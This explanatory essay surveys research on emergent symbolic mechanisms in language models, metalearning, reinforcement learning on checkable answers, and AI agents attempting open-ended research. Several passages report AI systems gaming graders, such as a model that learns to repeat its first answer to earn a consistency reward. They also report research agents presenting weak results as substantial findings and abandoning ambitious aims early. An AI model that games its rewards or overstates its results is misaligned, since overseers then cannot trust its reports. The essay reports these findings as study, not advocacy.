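If neural networks needed built-in symbols, those trained only to predict text should not develop symbol-like machinery. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for such machinery in Llama 3 70B in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave the model two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made of arbitrary words, and it completed a third correctly 95% of the time.

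Yang and colleagues traced the answer to three groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Heads in the early layers mark each word by its role, A or B, according to which earlier word it matches. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in the later layers find the word that fills that role. When the researchers copied the activity of the role-marking heads from an ABA prompt into an ABB prompt whose two worked examples ended in the same words, the model's preference shifted towards the ABA answer. When they disabled the most important heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. The roles still carried traces of the particular words, which the researchers suggest may explain why a problem's content affects models' reasoning, as they note it also affects people's.

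Li and Webb then trained networks from scratch on a similar task to find out what produces this machinery. They edited each network's internal code for A or B, left the words unchanged, and measured how often the network switched to the other pattern. A high rate means the network stores the rule separately from the words.

| What varied | Less diverse training | Switched | More diverse training | Switched |
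|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Words that appear in only one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

The networks' design mattered much less. Three transformers, each missing one feature that seemed useful for symbols, still switched about 90 to 100% of the time. A plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, switched every time in all five runs, although it needed about twice as many training steps to learn the task. The inputs were only five words long, and the networks developed only part of the machinery found in Llama. Even so, the results agree with the coverage condition, and Webb also led the 2023 review that recommended building the tendency in.

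Variable binding can appear in the same way. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on short programs with lines such as "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", mixed with distracting lines, and asked for the value of w. At first it guessed numbers and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to use the first or second line, where the answer often is, and its accuracy rose to 56%. Later it learned to follow the chain of assignments and passed 99.9%. The model kept the shortcut, and the general method overrode it only when necessary.

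In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested larger networks. They fitted an equation based on Smolensky's role-and-filler method to the internal vectors of seven language models, most of them with more than 10 billion weights. They then replaced GPT-OSS-20B's own vectors for the input with the equation's output while the model did arithmetic, logic, code and grammar tasks. Its accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task.

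McCoy and colleagues also used the equation to make precise edits to the model's vectors. They gave the model "The economists stopped the polite tourists" and changed the role of "polite", and the model behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time. In other tests, the equation often gave the right vectors for word-role pairings missing from the data used to fit it, which would be impossible if the network stored each pairing as an unrelated item.

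The researchers chose which roles to look for, and the equation describes the vectors without explaining how the network makes them. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, found a weaker pattern in four models. Some attention heads clearly tracked who acted on whom, but the models' overall representations reflected grammar more than these roles, whereas people gave the roles more weight when judging similarity. A model can therefore encode who did what to whom but give that information too little weight in its overall representations.

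As Yang and colleagues conclude, the findings count against the 2020 claim by Greff and colleagues that networks do not learn to process information symbolically as a by-product of training. They also partly support Fodor and Pylyshyn, since the networks that succeed seem to do so by developing something like symbols. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that the abilities once taken as evidence for symbols in the mind no longer distinguish people from networks. They still see a gap in compositionality, though they call it "smaller than ever before". One remaining failure they cite is that image generators sometimes attach properties to the wrong objects.

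### The bitter lesson

The AI researcher Richard Sutton has a more general objection to building in structure, which he calls the bitter lesson. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) summarises it as the claim that, over seventy years of AI research, general methods that scale with computation have consistently beaten hand-coded knowledge. Large prompted models overtook Scallop, and something similar seems to be happening on ARC, where AlexNot's hand-written detectors trail trained models by about 80 points.

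There are exceptions. *The Illusion of Replacement* also cites a study by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh of networks that predict the forces between atoms. Networks with a built-in rule that rotating a molecule rotates the forces with it kept their advantage over ordinary networks as the scale increased. The rule is exactly true, so more data never contradicts it. The rules of logic in Lean are also exactly true, and the strongest mathematical systems use them unchanged. But a built-in guess about how to divide a scene into objects may be wrong, and a larger network may learn a better division from data.

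Structure can also be worth adding when data are scarce. Needing a tenth as much data matters little to a developer with trillions of words, but it could determine whether a network is usable for a rare disease with a few hundred recorded cases.

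## Training directly for the missing skill

Researchers who would rather not build structure into networks explain the gaps differently. They argue that ordinary networks could learn the missing skills, but that developers have rarely trained them to do so.

### The problem of incentive and practice

Irie and Lake call this the problem of incentive and practice. Training adjusts a network's weights to improve a score, called the objective. If the objective leaves out the behaviour that people want, the network has no incentive to develop it, and if the training data contain no occasions for that behaviour, the network gets no practice at it.

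Their clearest example is forgetting. A researcher who trains a network on one task after another wants it to do well on all of them at the end, but the usual objective covers only the current task, so it doesn't penalize forgetting the earlier ones. In the café example, the second task scored the network only on coffee, so getting the earlier order wrong did not lower its score.

The same reasoning explains Irie and Lake's doubts about hand-designed remedies. The researcher wants the network to keep getting the old task right, but a penalty for changing important weights measures only how far those weights have moved. Training may therefore keep the penalty low while the network still gets worse at the old task.

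### Putting the skill into the objective

Irie and Lake's remedy is metalearning, the method behind Lake and Baroni's 2023 experiment with nonsense words. Each training episode has three parts: a demonstration sequence S, a query X and a target Y. Training looks for the weights θ that maximise

Σₑ log p_θ(Yₑ | Sₑ, Xₑ),

where e runs over the episodes. In words, the network should give a high probability to the right response after reading the demonstrations and the query. Whoever designs the episodes chooses the skill by choosing what goes into the three parts.

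| Skill | Demonstrations | Query | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombining parts | "skip" means A, "jump" means B, "jump twice" means B B | "skip twice" | A A |
| Learning without forgetting | Labelled animals, then labelled written characters | New pictures of both kinds | The right labels for both |
| Learning from few examples | One or a few labelled pictures of each new class | Other pictures from those classes | Their labels |
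| Reasoning in steps | Usually none | A problem | The whole solution, with its steps |

The queries now cover every task in the sequence, which is the change that matters for forgetting. A network that forgets the animals while learning the characters gets a worse score, so training favours weights that prevent this.

Irie and colleagues tested this on Split-MNIST, a standard test in which a learner sees handwritten digits a few at a time. The test would have been too easy for an ordinary transformer, which keeps all the demonstrations available in its input, so they used a variant whose memory has a fixed size and changes with every new picture. The network therefore had to learn what to keep. It learned the digits in sequence without catastrophic forgetting, a real success on a small problem where earlier hand-designed methods had failed. The knowledge sits in the network's temporary memory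 and its weights stay fixed, so the result is little evidence of whether a network could accumulate skills over months.

To teach a network to learn from few examples, researchers change the labels in every episode, as the 2023 experiment did with word meanings, so the network has to work them out from the demonstrations. Hochreiter and colleagues used this method in 2001 to train a recurrent network that needed fewer examples than ordinary training does. Santoro and colleagues applied it to images in 2016, and Mishra and colleagues extended it to transformer-like networks in 2018. Irie and Lake report that networks trained this way often outperform hand-designed learning algorithms on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and Mini-ImageNet, a collection of photographs.

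Ordinary language-model training may supply some of the same incentives. A novel might introduce a nickname in its first chapter and use it for 300 pages. A model that picks up the nickname from its first appearance will predict the later pages better, which rewards learning from one example. Textbooks contain problems worked out in steps, so predicting them rewards writing out the steps. Irie and Lake think that some of the most impressive abilities of language models probably come from this structure in their training text. But the practice is uneven because nobody designed it, and combinations that seldom appear in text get little of it.

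Irie and Lake acknowledge that metalearning relies on new episodes resembling the training episodes, so a network that has practised one kind of multi-step problem will probably not manage a very different kind. Someone also has to design the process that generates the episodes. They suggested ARC puzzles as a natural next application but worried that there were too few to train on. If the ARC Prize Foundation is right about how developers prepared their models, the developers solved this shortage by having models generate millions of puzzles.

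### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Good worked solutions take a lot of effort to write, but for many problems a program can check the final answer. Reinforcement learning trains reasoning models using the result of that check instead of a written solution. DeepSeek trained R1 with a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization, and He and colleagues used the same method in their experiments on data structures.

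Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and six numbers, such as 15 and 30, are multiples of both, so the answer is 47. One training step might go like this:

1. The model writes eight solutions, choosing its tokens with some randomness. Two reach 47. The other six add 33 to 20, count the shared multiples twice and answer 53.
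2. A program compares each answer with 47 and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives 1.73 for the right solutions and −0.58 for the wrong ones.
4. Training changes the weights to make the tokens of the right solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantages. A cap limits how much the model can change in one step.

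Leaving out the cap, the weights move in the direction

Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log p_θ(yᵢ | x),

where x is the problem, yᵢ is the i-th solution, Aᵢ is its advantage and ∇ gives the change in the weights that would most increase the expression after it.

The program never shows the model how to subtract the shared multiples. The model had to do it at least once by itself, and training then made it more common. So the method can strengthen a skill that the model shows occasionally, but it can't create one that the model never shows. If all eight solutions are wrong, or all are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that step. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 92% of steps. The developer therefore has to choose problems that the model sometimes gets right.

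The check also covers only the answer, so a solution that reaches 47 by a faulty argument earns the same reward as a sound one. This may partly explain why GPT-5 gave wrong explanations for some of its correct verdicts on syllogisms.

The method has worked very well where it applies. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students, language models without this training usually solved fewer than 30% of the problems, while the reasoning models of 2024 and early 2025 solved between 50% and 80%. The newer models differed in other ways too, so the training may not explain the whole gap. He and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, using copies of one model. The copies that practised whole tasks also coped when the test data had a different shape, such as more lopsided search trees.

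Even so, the trained skill often extends only to problems similar to those the model practised. Vashishtha and colleagues' model learned to answer counterfactual questions about if-else programs but still failed more than 90% of the time on programs with while loops.

### Work that is hard to score

This kind of practice can close a gap only if someone can write both the task and a way to score it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks, where success is quick and easy to check, and on open-ended tasks, where deciding what would count as success is part of the work.

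The distinction is whether a program can check the work, not whether the work is routine or creative. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years when Alpöge and Claude proved it, but a computer could check their proof. A memo recommending which of two research projects to fund is much easier to write, but no program can grade it.

The most detailed evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power. The agent also had web access, but could not look up the findings because they were not yet public. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

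The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. They tested their ideas on small, hand-made or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on one of the questions in a different harness, failed in nearly all the same ways.

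These failures fit the incentive account fairly well. A model trained on tasks that end when the tests pass has had little practice at deciding that its own finished result is not good enough. But the study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that a machine had written the submissions and preferred their own approach to each question. Kapoor and Narayanan helped write both this study and the essay about the chasm, so the two are not independent. Developers have since released several stronger models.

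A task can be long and messy without being open-ended in this sense. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's store. The agent needed one avoidable intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. The aim was clear throughout, because success depended only on whether the app appeared in the store.

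Whether a program can check the work does not explain every weakness either. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI found that agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff delegated to them. They completed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. A program can largely test whether such code works, so difficulty and unfamiliarity must matter as well as verifiability. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days, while people judge which ideas and results to pursue.

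Training on a poorly chosen score can also teach a model the wrong thing. The models in Okumura's test could spot flaws in causal evidence but seldom mentioned them when asked for business advice. Developers tune assistants partly on people's preferences between responses, and a person who wants a recommendation may prefer one without caveats. This tuning may have taught the models to leave out the warnings, but this is only a guess because Okumura did not examine their training.

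### Graders, wider practice and transfer

One reply is that a model can do the scoring where a program cannot. Kirgis and colleagues required their agents to send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. If a model can recognise a weak design, a developer can use its verdicts as rewards. The agents responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats, but training might change that habit.

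The evidence for the graders is weaker than it looks. Across dozens of rounds, the AI reviews never recommended acceptance. A reviewer that rejects everything would have matched the human verdicts on these two papers, and nobody reports giving the same reviewers a good paper on the same question. A useful reward has to distinguish good work from bad. A model that trains against a grader for long enough may also learn to score well without doing better work. Lin and colleagues saw this on a small scale when a model rewarded for consistency learned to repeat its first answer.

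Developers can also train models on a wider range of tasks. Lawyers' work depends on judgement, but the company Harvey has built a benchmark from a range of realistic legal tasks. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, reports that GPT-5.4 completed none of them in March 2026 and that GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd argues that verifiability is a matter of degree and that the usual training methods still work on tasks that are harder to check, only more slowly. On this view, each new way of scoring expert work makes more of that work usable for training. The obstacle is the time that grading takes. A computer can compare a numerical answer with the correct one in a fraction of a second, while Kirgis and colleagues' graders needed days for each paper, and the training step described above requires grading eight attempts at every problem.

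The third reply is that skill carries over from verifiable work to other work without special training. Todd's best evidence is a benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety from the non-profit Redwood Research. Experts grade each argument, and models score well if their grades match the experts'. Models have improved steadily for three years, and if the trend holds they will match the experts in the first half of 2028. He also cites *TasteVal*, where results began to improve faster around the start of 2026. It measures taste in designing experiments by how well a model does with limited computing power, so it is evidence about a part of research taste that has been made verifiable. Neither result shows that transfer caused the improvement, since developers may have trained on similar material.

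Todd also distinguishes being worse at something from improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check, which could be true even if the gap in task length is growing. Suppose that models can handle verifiable tasks of 27 hours, that this length doubles every 3.6 months, and that open-ended work follows the same curve two years later. Models would now manage open-ended tasks of about 16 minutes. A year from now, the figures would be roughly 270 hours and 2.7 hours. The lag would still be two years, but the gap in task length would have grown tenfold.

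So the two sides disagree about whether the lag is growing, and few measurements bear on that. METR based its earlier time horizons on self-contained, well-specified tasks, but it has started to include tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives mixed results. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Yet according to the same summary, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar was presumably lower than usefulness. The two ratings are consistent with fast improvement, but they cannot show whether the lag is shrinking. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain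 hard to establish.

### Schooling and childhood

James McClelland, a psychologist who helped found connectionism, thinks people need practice to become systematic, as networks may. His *Capturing advanced human cognitive abilities with deep neural networks* (2022) starts from the premise that formal systems such as logic and mathematics are cultural inventions, and that the ability to use them depends on years of schooling. On this view, a network would need a similar education to reason like a scientist.

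He adds that schools teach these systems as more than symbol shuffling. His example is the psychologist Roger Shepard's proof of Pythagoras' theorem. Four copies of a right-angled triangle with sides a, b and c, where c is the longest, sit inside a large square so that the uncovered space forms two smaller squares, with areas a² and b². Sliding the triangles into the corners turns the uncovered space into a single tilted square with area c². The triangles cover the same area in both arrangements, so a² + b² = c². A pupil who follows this proof is reasoning about imagined objects and using symbols to keep track of them, which is a richer skill than the rule-following that Fodor and Pylyshyn described.

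McClelland thought practice with such material would not be enough, because people also set themselves goals, notice when they are getting nowhere, try again and teach themselves. He suspected that networks would have to take part in this sort of activity, from baking cookies with somebody to proving theorems, and that they might need new designs beyond the transformer. In 2022 he wrote that networks still had trouble building arguments with many intermediate steps. Reinforcement learning has since fixed much of that without replacing the transformer. He also thought the systems' human designers still had to find problems worth solving and organise the effort to solve them. That observation has held up better, since people also chose the problems for the proofs of 2026.

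The argument from schooling works for logic and algebra but not for the systematicity Fodor and Pylyshyn described. A child can understand "skip twice" before starting school, and adults who never went to school can say both that John loves the girl and that the girl loves John. Irie and Lake look for practice at this skill in ordinary life. A child who hears a new word often has to use it at once in a sentence nobody has said to them before, so the child has both a reason and a chance to recombine words. Children also have a reason to remember what they learn, because something from last month may matter today.

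Practice may also build such skills in children. Researchers have linked children's experience to how well they learn from a few examples, and preschoolers can work out the combined effect of two visual changes while infants apparently cannot. But preschoolers' brains are also more mature, so these findings do not separate the effects of practice from those of growth.

A child also gets far less practice than Lake and Baroni's network needed for one narrow skill, and far fewer words than a language model. Either everyday life provides much better practice than researchers' training episodes, or evolution has already supplied part of the ability. Irie and Lake know of no successful metalearning network whose training episodes matched both the content and the amount of a child's experience. Researchers could try this with recordings from head cameras worn by children. If a network became systematic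 after training on a few years of such recordings, practice would be a good explanation of the human ability as well as a way to give it to machines. If it needed a thousand times more, the case for some built-in structure in people would be stronger, even though networks can do without that structure by training on far more data.
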